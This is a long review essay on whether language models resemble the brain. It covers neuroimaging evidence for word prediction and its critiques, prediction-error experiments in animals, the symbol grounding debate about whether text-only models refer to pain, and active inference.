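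In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues looked for the prediction itself in ECoG recordings of people listening to a 30-minute podcast. They tested whether a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, could predict brain activity from before the speaker began to say the word. It could predict activity from as early as two seconds before. The fit was better when the context made the word predictable, as one would expect if the brain had activated the word in advance.

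In 2023, Caucheteux and colleagues reported that the brain predicts beyond the next word. Their regression predicted fMRI responses to stories better when it included the embeddings of future words as well as the current one. Frontal areas seemed to anticipate words further in the future than lower-level areas did, which is roughly what we would expect if the brain predicts hierarchically.

Together, these results appeared to support the claim that the brain predicts words. Schrimpf and colleagues' results also suggested that models fit the brain because both are optimised to predict the next word.

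### Does prediction explain the brain scores?

*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) offers another explanation. Predicting words well requires information about grammar, topic and meaning. To understand language, the brain needs that information too, whatever it uses it for. Next-word prediction may be just one of many training tasks that lead a model to find this information.

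Antonello and Huth took 97 sets of word representations from language models, translation systems and programs that label grammar, and used each to predict the fMRI responses of five people who had listened to about five hours of podcasts. As in the earlier work, representations that were better for predicting the next word also predicted the fMRI responses better, with a correlation of 0.85. But they also measured how well each representation could be used to reconstruct the others, which indicates how much generally useful information it contains. This measure had a correlation of 0.86 with how well the representations predicted the fMRI responses.

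They then repeated the analysis for an absurd hypothesis, that the listeners' brains were translating the podcasts into German. The better a representation could reproduce the internal activity of an English-to-German translation system, the higher its brain score tended to be (a correlation of 0.78). None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so their brains were presumably not translating. The two measures probably share a common cause, just as children with bigger feet tend to have bigger vocabularies because they are older.

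Antonello and Huth also compared GPT-2's layers. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but brain scores peaked between 60% and 80% of the way through the model and then fell sharply. In GPT-2 Small, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing about any brain area that the ninth layer did not already explain. If the brain contained a next-word prediction in a form like the model's, the last layer should have explained something more in at least one area.

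One could reply that the brain predicts ideas rather than exact words, and that the middle layers match ideas better. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but say nobody has stated it precisely enough to test. They argue that these brain scores would probably look the same if predictive coding were false, though they say their results are not evidence against the theory.

#### Simpler features

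Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They found that earlier studies had assigned scans to the training and test sets at random, which often put one sentence of a passage in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. This is a problem because the fMRI signal changes slowly, so two scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading.

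To show how much this matters, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contain no information about language, only which passage a scan belongs to and which scans are close in time. With random splits, these features predicted the passage-reading data better than GPT2-XL did, and their score on the story-listening data was over 100 times GPT2-XL's. When the researchers kept each passage or story entirely within either the training or the test set, GPT2-XL did no better than chance on the stories.

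They then tested how much of GPT2-XL's remaining score they could explain with simple features. One was an embedding for each word that stays the same in every context.

| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT2-XL's score explained |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, first experiment (fMRI, 9 people) | Sentence length, sentence position, fixed word embeddings | 81% |
| Passages, second experiment (fMRI, 6 people) | The same | 90% |
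| Isolated sentences (ECoG, 5 people) | Position of the word in the sentence | 82% |

Untrained models did surprisingly well on the passages, but sentence length and position accounted for 98% of their score in one experiment and all of it in the other. An untrained transformer encodes both length and position, so its score is not evidence that the architecture is brain-like.

However, these datasets are small. The first passage experiment has only 384 sentences, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that context might matter more in datasets with many hours of recordings per person. Their results undermine the best-known evidence for a close match, but they don't show that there is no match.

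*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a larger dataset and avoided the random splits. The dataset contains fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, each listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language. The model's activity predicted brain activity in many of the same regions in all three groups, including areas long associated with language. So the correspondence is real and does not depend on features specific to English.

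But fixed word embeddings predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT, a transformer that uses context. Context did add something within BERT, whose last layer explained variation that its context-free input layer did not in 46 of 416 brain regions. The reverse was not true in any region. However, the 46 regions were not concentrated in the areas expected to handle context. Yang and colleagues conclude that brains and models may share information about what words mean without computing it in the same way.

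They also calculated surprisal at each layer and found that it did not rise and fall with the brain scores. This is weaker evidence against next-word prediction than it sounds, because BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. A listener, who has not heard the rest of the sentence, could not calculate BERT's surprisal.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) sets a much higher standard, which none of its 146 comparisons met. To count as aligned with the brain, a model's features have to predict brain activity better than controls such as random numbers or the same features shifted in time. They also have to reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy in the right places when a relevant component is removed, and come reasonably close to the consistency of the brain recordings.

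Jia checked whether the method could detect a real match by using one brain recording in place of the model. In one dataset, repeated recordings passed the test of similarity patterns. In the podcast dataset, one person's recordings did not match another's, so a model's failure there is weak evidence that it differs from the brain. The models' features had a positive raw correlation with brain activity in only 35 of 414 comparisons, which suggests that Jia's data and methods detected much less of the usual effect than other studies do. Jia's result justifies stricter controls, but it doesn't show that models and brains have nothing in common.

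### Does the brain activate words before it hears them?

Goldstein and colleagues found information about a word in brain activity before the word was heard. This seems harder to explain without prediction, but it could arise because neighbouring words carry information about each other. Suppose a listener hears "Sherlock Holmes" several times in a story, and a researcher fits a regression that uses the embedding of "Holmes" to predict brain activity 300 milliseconds before "Holmes" begins. At that moment, the brain is responding to "Sherlock". The regression can learn to associate "Holmes" with the response to "Sherlock", and so predict the earlier activity correctly even if the listener never predicts the next word.

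Schönmann and colleagues tested whether this could produce the whole effect. They first reproduced Goldstein and colleagues' results with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Embeddings predicted brain activity before a word began, and did so better for predictable words. In three people for whom they had a lot of data, this advantage ranged from 17% to 46%. Even arbitrary embeddings, which assign each word random numbers unrelated to its meaning, worked well.

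They then applied the regression to things that cannot predict, in place of the brain. In one test, it used a word's embedding to predict the embeddings of earlier words. In another, it used the embedding to predict the sound of the speech before the word began. Both supposed signs of prediction appeared in the sound. The next word's embedding predicted it better than chance, and better still when the next word was predictable. The advantage for predictable words was missing from the sound of one dataset, whose speech was less natural, but appeared in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

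Goldstein and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. They removed repeated word pairs from the analysis and subtracted from each embedding whatever could be predicted from the neighbouring word. The effect in the brain remained after both corrections, but Schönmann and colleagues found that the effect in the sound recording did too. The corrections change the embeddings but leave the links between words in the speech itself, where the regression can learn them again.

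A reviewer of the paper asked whether the distinction makes sense, since people learn the statistics of language and prediction might just be sensitivity to those statistics. Schönmann and colleagues replied that representing the current word, as a sound recording does, differs from generating an expectation about the next one. They propose that activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if the effect is stronger in the brain than in a system that cannot predict. They did not find a stronger effect in the brain, but they do not claim that the brain never predicts words.

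In *Language Models*, a commentary on their work, Antonello adds that these methods are correlational and that the field needs experiments that intervene on the brain.

#### Is the activity before a word the same as the activity after it?

Azizpour and colleagues reasoned that if the brain activates "Holmes" early, the activity before the word should resemble the activity the word causes. They used about ten hours of MEG recordings per person and the ECoG recordings from Goldstein and colleagues' podcast study. As before, embeddings predicted activity before the word, even after they corrected for the eight preceding words.

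Next, they fitted the regression to activity 300 milliseconds after the start of each word, when the response was strongest, and applied the same weights to activity before the word. The weights predicted activity only in a narrow window just before the word, which could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the earlier effect. The rest of the activity before a word had a different pattern from the activity after it.

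Azizpour and colleagues also tried to reproduce Caucheteux and colleagues' result with these faster recordings. Adding the next word's embedding did not help predict the response at the start of the current word. It helped only once people had heard the next word. They suspect that fMRI had blurred the responses to neighboring words together, because each measurement in the earlier study covered 1.5 seconds, enough time for several words.

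One reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that the brain may not represent a predicted word in the same way as a word it has heard. In Rao and Ballard's network, predictions and errors are different signals in different neurons. The authors accepted that their first test rules out only early activation of the same pattern that hearing the word produces. They replied that adding future words to the regression should have revealed predictions in any form that a linear regression can detect, but it revealed none.

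That reply is reasonable but leaves a gap. A listener can predict only what the earlier words reveal about the next one. In their main analysis, Azizpour and colleagues removed from each embedding whatever could be linearly predicted from the neighbouring embeddings, which may have removed much of what a listener could have anticipated. They report the same pattern with the original embeddings, but the current word's embedding comes from GPT-2, which uses it to predict the next word. If the brain's prediction resembles GPT-2's, that embedding may already capture it, leaving little for the next word's embedding to add. The journal *eLife*'s editors called Azizpour and colleagues' findings valuable and the evidence for their main conclusions incomplete.

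#### Newer evidence for similarity

In a 2026 *NeuroImage* study, Kölbl and colleagues found that signs of word expectancy in the brain align with the probabilities that a language model gives to words. According to a news article credited to El Ezzi, this implies that brains and models "obey identical core mathematical laws of information processing". The study supports the claim that the brain has expectations about words, and that these are often similar to a model's. But two systems that have learned the same language should have similar expectations whatever mechanisms they use. For example, both should treat "stove" as more likely than "violin" after "kettle on the".

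Another study by the group, *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models*, recorded 29 people listening to a German audiobook. Brain activity changed before nouns began, which the researchers interpret as enhanced anticipation. This result does not depend on a regression with embeddings, so Schönmann and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But German nouns often follow an article or an adjective, and some of the activity before a noun may be a response to that word. A comparison with the sound recording, or with other words that follow articles, would help to separate anticipation of the noun from the response to the word before it.

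In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Goldstein and colleagues found that deeper layers of a language model best matched later activity in the brain's language areas, as if the brain went through similar steps in a similar order over a few hundred milliseconds. Yang and colleagues found no consistent link between deeper layers and higher brain areas, but they acknowledge that fMRI may be too slow to show such a sequence. If Goldstein's result holds up, it is one of the better pieces of evidence that the brain and language models process language similarly, since a shared order of steps is more specific than shared information. It would still be evidence about how the brain builds up the meaning of a word it has heard, and would not show that the brain predicts the next word.

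### Human predictions differ from a model's

Among transformers, surprisal from models that predict words better matches brain data worse, the opposite of what one might expect if brains predicted words as models do. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) used surprisal from 17 models in three families to predict two sets of fMRI recordings, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from people reading the passages that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed. In both sets, surprisal from larger models fit the data worse. The trend on the passages was no longer statistically significant when Lin and Schuler averaged the data across people, but earlier studies had found the same trend in reading times.

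The likely reason is that large models are too good at predicting rare words. Suppose a story about a ship mentions a "bosun". A small model might give the word a probability of 1 in 1,000, a surprisal of about 10 bits. A large model trained on many more sea stories might give it 1 in 50, or 5.6 bits. A typical reader slows down by about as much as the small model's estimate would predict.

This result concerns models' predictions, not their internal activity. Lin and Schuler note that in other studies, the activity of larger models predicted brain recordings better. The two findings are compatible if, as Antonello and Huth argue, a larger model represents more of what is useful for understanding language. But they cast some doubt on the idea that brain scores are high because the brain makes the same predictions as the model. Lin and Schuler also tested models that are old and small by current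 standards, and they expect newer, larger ones to fit substantially worse.

People also seem to predict unevenly over the course of a sentence. In *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, Zou, Poeppel and Ding measured the brain's response to the surprisal of morphemes, the smallest units of meaning. The response was stronger within a phrase than at the start of a new one, both in three MEG experiments and in recordings from people listening to English stories. In "the old stone bridge collapsed", the brain's response should follow the model's surprisal more closely at "bridge" than at "collapsed", which starts a new phrase.

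ESI, the Frankfurt institute where some of the researchers work, explains this as a compromise between accurate prediction and limited working memory. Grouping words into phrases leaves the brain less to keep track of. A transformer doesn't need to do this because its whole context remains available.

In an additional experiment with Mandarin materials, people had to guess the next morpheme, and their guesses agreed with the model about as well at the start of a phrase as inside one. They could evidently use information from the previous phrase when asked to guess, but their brains seemed to use less of it while listening. Another possibility is that the brain is still processing the phrase that has just ended, and this weakens its response to the new one.

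Reading times and brain responses are effects that people rarely write about, and here models resemble people only in part.

### Do people learn language by predicting words?

Almost all of this evidence comes from adults who already know their language. An adult might have learned the language in some way other than by predicting words, and now predict them because it helps in a noisy room or a fast conversation. Or a child's brain might learn from its errors in predicting sounds, objects and other people's actions, with the next word only a small part of what it predicts. Brain scores cannot distinguish these possibilities because they measure what information the brain has, not how the brain acquired it.

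Children also learn from far less data than language models do. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear about 73 million by the age of ten, while large models train on trillions of tokens. Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model predicts brain responses well even after a "developmentally realistic amount of training". This would make it more plausible that children learn by predicting words, but Feghhi and colleagues list the study among those that used random splits of the passage data, so it needs repeating with better splits. Even if the result held, it would show only that a model can learn useful features by predicting words when trained on about as many as a child hears, not that children learn this way.

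Antonello and Huth suggest that finding a neural circuit that uses prediction as an objective for learning language would be strong evidence. This would be very difficult in people, because it requires recording from individual neurons over a long period. In animals, researchers can at least look for the prediction errors that such a circuit would need.

### Prediction errors in the visual cortex

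Vision researchers have also struggled to distinguish prediction from the passive effects of earlier stimuli. A neuron that responds to an image usually responds less when the image repeats. According to predictive coding, this happens because the brain has come to expect the image, so the prediction error is smaller. But neurons also adapt, becoming less responsive after recent activity, and this requires no expectations. In a simple oddball test, where a rare image interrupts a run of common ones, both explanations imply a large response to the rare image.

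The local and global oddball test separates responses to a change in the images from responses to a broken expectation. An animal repeatedly sees the image sequence A A A B. The final B is a local oddball because it differs from the images just before it, but the animal has learned to expect it. Occasionally the sequence is A A A A instead. The last A matches the images before it but breaks the learned pattern, so it is a global oddball.

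| Final image | Response if neurons only adapt | Response if neurons signal prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| B, as usual | Large, because the image has changed | Small, because the animal expects it |
| A, on rare trials | Small, because the image has repeated | Large, because the animal expects B |

Westerberg, Bastos and colleagues ran this test on mice and monkeys while recording individual neurons in many areas of the cortex. In the early visual areas, the results looked like adaptation, since neurons fired strongly at the expected B but responded little to the unexpected A. Responses to the broken pattern appeared mainly in higher areas.

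This result is a problem for the version of predictive coding that Rao and Ballard simulated, in which every level computes errors and sends them upwards. If the animal's brain predicted B and sent that prediction down to the early visual areas, an A should have produced an error there. The result fits better with a brain in which higher areas learn patterns over time and early areas respond mostly to what the animal is currently seeing.

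A defender of the theory could say that early visual areas predict only simpler things, such as how an edge continues across an image, the subject of Rao and Ballard's original simulation. A sequence of separate images may be too abstract for them. Some neurons in the early visual cortex of mice also show what look like error signals under other conditions. They fire strongly when a mouse is running through a virtual corridor and the scene suddenly stops moving, apparently because what the mouse sees no longer matches what its movement should produce.

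OpenScope's predictive processing project is meant to find out whether such cases share a mechanism. OpenScope is a programme at the Allen Institute in Seattle that runs experiments proposed by the wider scientific community. In a 2025 plan, the researchers proposed to show mice several kinds of unexpected event, including a rare image in a run of identical ones, a break in a learned sequence, an image with the wrong timing, and a mismatch between the animal's running and what it sees. In each case, they would record from different types of neuron and different layers of the cortex. If the same neurons signal all of these errors, the cortex may have a general circuit for computing them. If different neurons respond to each, "prediction error" would be a name for several mechanisms, and we could learn little from a running mouse about how a person hears a sentence.

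## Can a model that learned from text know what its words refer to?

Brain recordings suggest that language models and brains share some information about what words mean, but the recordings don't show whether a model's words refer to anything. A model trained only on text can write that burns hurt, that aspirin eases a headache and that "a pain in the neck" usually means a nuisance, but it has never had a headache. Some theorists conclude that its word "pain" refers to pain only because readers interpret it that way.

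"Knowing what pain is" can mean having accurate information about pain, using a word that refers to it, or being a creature to whom pain matters. One of these can be present without another. Doctors who believed that pain came from an imbalance of bodily fluids had poor information, but they were still referring to pain, since otherwise they could not have been wrong about it. A novelist might by chance describe a real woman in Leeds correctly in every detail, but the novel still wouldn't be about her. Pain matters to a newborn baby even though the baby has no information about it.

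### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one unknown symbol leads to several more, and the search never reaches anything the learner understands. Someone who already spoke another language would find this difficult, though codebreakers have done something similar with ancient languages by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks learning Chinese this way would be impossible as a first language, even for someone who could also read all of Chinese literature.

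Harnad was arguing against the theory that the mind is a symbol system, which manipulates tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. We could replace "pain" with "X17" throughout such a system and it would work as before. The user supplies the meaning of the tokens, as a reader does for the words in a book.

Harnad proposes connecting some words to the senses. People learn which features of the images on their retinas distinguish horses from other animals, and this ties the word "horse" to horses. If they have learned "stripes" the same way, they can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time they see one. Only a basic set of words needs a direct connection to the senses, because the others can be connected through descriptions like this one. The word "pain" would be connected to signals from the person's own body. Someone who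 has had a few ordinary pains could then understand a description of the pain of a kidney stone.

A language model differs somewhat from the systems Harnad had in mind. It is a neural network, and he thought neural networks might connect names to sensory input, but a text-only model receives only symbols. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how Harnad's problem applies to such models. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and calculates more vectors from it. The vectors for "pain" and "ache" are similar even though the words look different. That similarity comes from how people use the words in text, so something else would have to make the vectors about pain.

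Models have since learned to converse in Chinese from text, which is more than the dictionary example would suggest. In *Language writ large*, written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad still holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the connection to things through the senses and movement. He suggests that their apparent depth may come partly from constraints that exist in human language at a large scale. This defence is reasonable, but it makes grounding harder to detect. If a system can talk sensibly about pain without grounding, sensible talk is not evidence of grounding, and a lack of grounding may not cause mistakes in conversation. Harnad had already accepted in 1990 that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the human mind, and that a machine that performs well enough may not need it.

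### The argument from action

For theorists of predictive processing, adding a camera would not be enough, because a system can watch the world without ever doing anything in it. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, contrast the generative models of living things with the "passive" ones that AI systems learn. Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark are among the authors. With some details from their related work, the argument goes like this:

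1. Organisms learn generative models so that they can act. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representation in active inference*, write that the brain learns such models to navigate the world, "not (or not solely) to understand it".
2. To choose an action, an organism has to predict how the action will change what it senses. Its model must therefore include its own body and the effects of its movements.
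3. Acting puts these predictions to the test. When the model is wrong, the error comes from the world and not from somebody's description of it. This ties the model to the world.
4. Some of these actions keep the organism alive, so its model has to represent what is good or bad for it. Some things therefore matter to it.
5. Genuine understanding develops only on this basis.
6. Generative AI systems learn from data that they neither chose nor affected, so they lack the basis for genuine understanding.

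Suppose a toddler touches a hot oven door. It hurts, she pulls her hand away, and the pain fades. She has learned something about what causes pain and what reduces it, and she has a reason to care. When her father says "that hurts, doesn't it?", she can connect the word to something she can already predict and avoid. A language model that learned from text gets only a description of the event, such as "The toddler burned her hand on the oven."

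Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, uses his cat to illustrate how an animal that acts can learn the difference between causes and things that merely go together. He usually sees his furniture when he sees the cat, but neither causes the other. Treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing, and sometimes a painful scratch. A language model gets at best "a kind of verbal fossil trail" of what people did and what happened next. Clark compares the model to someone who can read the results of every past experiment but cannot run a new one.

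Clark thinks it is too quick to say that language models only model text, since people use words to describe how things look, taste and sound. He objects instead that a model cannot test what it has learned.

The comparison with a library of experiments also supports the other side. A doctor who has read the trials of a painkiller knows that it relieves pain, even if other people ran every trial. Records of experiments describe what happened when someone intervened, so they contain information about causes. The reader can't run the particular experiment that would settle a remaining doubt. That limits how much a model can learn and how easily it can correct its mistakes, but it's less clear why it would stop a model's word "pain" from referring to pain. Astronomers can't act on a distant star, but they still refer to it. Clark could reply that astronomers have acted on plenty of nearer things,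 and that "star" inherits its grounding as "zebra" does. But then we need to know how much direct contact is enough, and whether other people's contact counts.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that understanding develops only through action. Organisms may well get their understanding that way, but it doesn't follow that there is no other way. In an update to the argument, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, allow that a passive learner with enough varied data might arrive at an effective model of the world. They doubt that this would be sufficient, because a system that cannot experiment may never get beyond what people already know and express. They compare three approaches to building future AI: continuing to train on human data, letting systems learn by acting on their surroundings, and letting them learn by acting together with people. They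 suggest that the last might give AI systems a model of the world that they share with us, though they say that it remains largely unexplored. (Many models now also act through software tools, which the next section discusses.)

The limits in the 2025 paper mostly concern discovery and adaptation, and the words of a model with those limits might still refer to things. For example, a model that could never discover a new painkiller might still use the word "pain" to refer to pain.

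A thermostat acts on the world and corrects its errors, but nobody supposes that the temperature matters to it, so the claim that things matter to organisms has to be considered separately. *The Problem of Meaning*, a paper on the free energy principle, similarly argues that the information a computer processes means something to its users but nothing to the computer. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, things matter to organisms because of interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. A later section covers whether wants could arise without it.

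### Could reference come from somewhere else?

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. They learn about it from others, and when one of them tells a doctor that her daughter is in pain, she is clearly referring to pain. So a person can refer to a sensation she has never had. This doesn't prove that text alone is enough to learn what words refer to, because she has a body, has seen people wince and has probably felt grief or nausea.

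One explanation is that words get their reference from their history in a community. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell the difference. Similarly, a language model learned the word "pain" from the writing of people who had felt it. However, the word "pain" on a packet of tablets has a similar history, and we don't usually think the packet itself refers to anything.

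Mollo and Millière therefore require more than a chain of causes. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, including sensorimotor grounding, and argue that referential grounding is the central kind. On their account, a model's internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and its history has given it the function of doing so, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood.

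Mollo and Millière think that reinforcement learning from human feedback can provide this history. If a model writes that a deeper burn always hurts more, a human evaluator might mark the answer down, because a deep burn can destroy the nerves and hurt less. If training repeatedly rewards answers for being true of burns, it favours internal states that track burns over states that track only what people tend to write about them. They also accept that models can refer to things in limited domains without human feedback.

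This account makes reference depend on how the model was trained. If evaluators couldn't check the facts and rewarded whatever sounded convincing, the function of the model's internal states would be to track what convinces evaluators. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection, which is that it is unclear what referential grounding achieves if Mollo and Millière decline to say whether models understand language. Grounding achieves less than understanding, but it would allow a model's sentences about pain to be true or false in their own right.

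The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the debate overemphasizes reference. They held that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. For example, pain follows injury, makes people pull away, keeps them awake, responds to morphine and differs from fear. A model could learn these relations from text. The view also suits words such as "justice", since people can't learn what justice is by having someone point at it.

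Text contains a surprising amount of this structure. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes earlier work in which the relations between colour words inside language models resembled those between colours in human perception. Other researchers found that text-only models could reason about directions such as left and right. As the section on shared prediction argued, a good predictor of text has to capture some of what the text describes.

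A pattern of relations between words may fit more than one set of things, so it may not settle what the words refer to. Similarly, a map with no place names might match two different islands equally well. But labelling one or two towns would usually settle which island it shows, and the rest of the map would then provide information about that island. The same may be true of language. Relations between words could supply most of what a model knows about pain, while the history of the word "pain", or feedback on whether the model's answers are true, connects those relations to actual pain. If so, a text-only model can refer to pain, and the more useful question is how good its information about pain is.

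### How much do models know about sensations?

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests looking for measurable differences between what grounded and ungrounded systems learn. If there are none, there is little reason to think grounding matters for explaining behaviour.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,400 words, using two existing sets of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven of the rated features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, aren't tied to any particular sense or movement. Six are sensory, and five concern movement, such as how much people experience something through leg movements. For each feature, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as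 another person did.

| Model | Trained on images? | General features matched (of 7) | Sensory features matched (of 6) | Movement features matched (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Text was enough for some features. GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad things are had a correlation of 0.90 with the average human ratings. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, its correlation for leg and foot actions was only 0.38. We would expect this pattern if models resemble people mainly in what people write about, because people write about whether things are nice far more often than about which limbs they use. Xu and colleagues consider this explanation but also suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Their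 results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The feature closest to pain is interoception. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) explains that interoception ratings cover sensations inside the body, including emotional ones. GPT-3.5's interoception ratings fell well short of human agreement, whereas GPT-4's matched it.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest for features closely associated with vision in human ratings. This association accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement, against 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. But OpenAI has not published enough about the two GPT models to rule out other causes of the improvement. Gemini had also trained on images, yet it did even worse than GPT-3.5 on internal sensations (interoception), so images alone can't explain GPT-4's success with them.

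When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much they experienced each thing, the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question to how much "human beings" experience it. GPT-4's score is therefore evidence that it has information about what people feel, not that it feels anything.

These models date from 2023, but a more recent experiment also suggests that a missing body isn't the main obstacle to good ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words. They then compared which pairs of words the model and people treated as similar in their sensory and movement features. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had not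 merely memorised the words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's score for movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, although the model can process images. Fine-tuning gave the model more reports from people with senses, but didn't add any senses. However, a version fine-tuned on questions and answers about sensory features improved very little at giving ratings. What a model learns in one format may not be available in another, so a high rating score doesn't guarantee that the model will use the information elsewhere.

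Adding vision also seems to have a modest effect on how well models match the brain during reading. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compares vision-language models with matched text-only ones. The vision-language models had a larger advantage on sentences with more visual content, but visual content explained only 2.0% of the variation between sentences for one pair of models and 2.8% for the other.

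### Does this matter for a model told to avoid causing pain?

Suppose a hospital uses a text-only model to plan treatment and instructs it to avoid causing patients pain. If the model's word "pain" didn't refer to pain, we might worry that it would reduce complaints instead. But a patient who has received a drug that prevents movement and too little anaesthetic, for example, may be in agony and unable to complain.

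A text-only model can get this case right because people have written about it. If it also handles infants, stoical patients and people with dementia correctly, then its plans depend on pain and not just on complaints, which is what the hospital needs. Having felt pain does not guarantee this, since a hospital manager who has had toothache might still improve the ward's pain scores by discouraging patients from reporting pain.

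The instruction also does not require pain to matter to the model the way it matters to an animal. A torturer minds his own pain, and his experience of it may make him better at hurting others. The hospital needs a system that reliably acts to prevent other people's pain. Whether training can produce such a system depends on whether it can give a model the right motives, which a model could lack even with perfect information about pain.

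Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical concern. They argue that we trust other people partly because we share experiences, goals and a social world with them, and that a chatbot's fluency can make us overestimate how much we share with it. A nurse who has had a needle in the back of her hand will think of the pain when she sees the treatment plan, without being asked about it. A model may have the same information and fail to mention it.

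Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a difference of this kind. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and word associations. Compared with people in an earlier study, the models gave more word associations and fewer internal states. The researchers also measured whether models used each category for the same words as people did. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models were not reliably better, and training on images did not close the gap. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave a similar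 result.

When the researchers instead asked models to rate words directly on properties such as emotion, the best models came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. They also found internal features in two Gemma models that matched some of the categories, and strengthening these features made the models mention the corresponding properties more often. The models had much of the information but did not use it as people do unless asked for it.

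Listing associations for "justice" is very different from planning an operation, and a model may be much more likely to mention pain when the prompt describes a patient. The hospital could test this by giving the model treatment plans that include a painful step without describing it as painful, and comparing how often the model and experienced nurses point out the pain.

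## Does acting in the world make a language model more like a brain?

Some language models produce only text, but others now run programs, use websites and control robots. If passivity were the main difference between language models and brains, the models that act should be much more brain-like than the chatbots of 2023. Active inference, which extends predictive processing to action, gives some support to the idea that acting makes a model more brain-like, because it treats human action as a product of prediction.

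### How a prediction could move a muscle

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on AI alignment, illustrates the theory with a cup of tea in Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose a woman's brain predicts that she will be holding a cup in a few seconds. Her hand is empty, so there is a prediction error. Her brain could remove the error by giving up the prediction, but she could also pick up the cup. According to active inference, she does so roughly like this:

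1. A high level of her brain predicts the result, a hand around a cup.
2. Lower levels infer what her muscles would most probably be doing if that result were about to come true. This is why the theory describes action as a kind of inference.
3. The lowest level predicts how far each muscle has contracted. For one muscle the prediction might be 0.75, while the muscle is actually at 0.6.
4. The muscle contracts until it reaches 0.75, and the error disappears.

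An eye can't do the last step because its light receptors have no control over the light that reaches them, so their errors have to change the brain's estimate instead. Kulveit places the difference between perception and action here, at the boundary of the body, and thinks much of the machinery behind that boundary could be the same for both. If the woman's muscles couldn't contract and someone else moved her arm, her muscles would be sense organs like any others.

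For her arm to move, her brain must also keep its prediction instead of accepting that the arm is still. Theorists of active inference usually explain this through precision, the weight a signal gets for its reliability. On this account, people can move only because their brains briefly give less weight to the evidence that they are not moving yet. If the prediction of 0.75 has a precision of 9 and the muscle's signal of 0.6 has a precision of 1, the brain's estimate is 0.735, and the muscle contracts towards it. With the precisions swapped, the estimate is 0.615 and the arm hardly moves.

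Filan objects that the woman could also reduce the error by looking at a photograph of her own hand holding the cup. Kulveit replies that a still photograph would not fit the rest of the woman's model of the world, but that better illusions do fool people. In the rubber hand experiments, a researcher strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time. People start to treat the rubber hand as their own, and react if someone attacks it with a knife. This suggests that the brain works out which body is its own by checking whether its senses agree. The experiments don't show that predictions drive the muscles. Kulveit acknowledges that this claim is more controversial among neuroscientists than the claim that the brain predicts its input.

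### Are predicting speech and producing it separate in people?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible future brain-like AI, sees a sharp difference here between people and language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". If the letter "a" comes next in a training text, training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. The model's prediction becomes its output once software picks one of the probable tokens.

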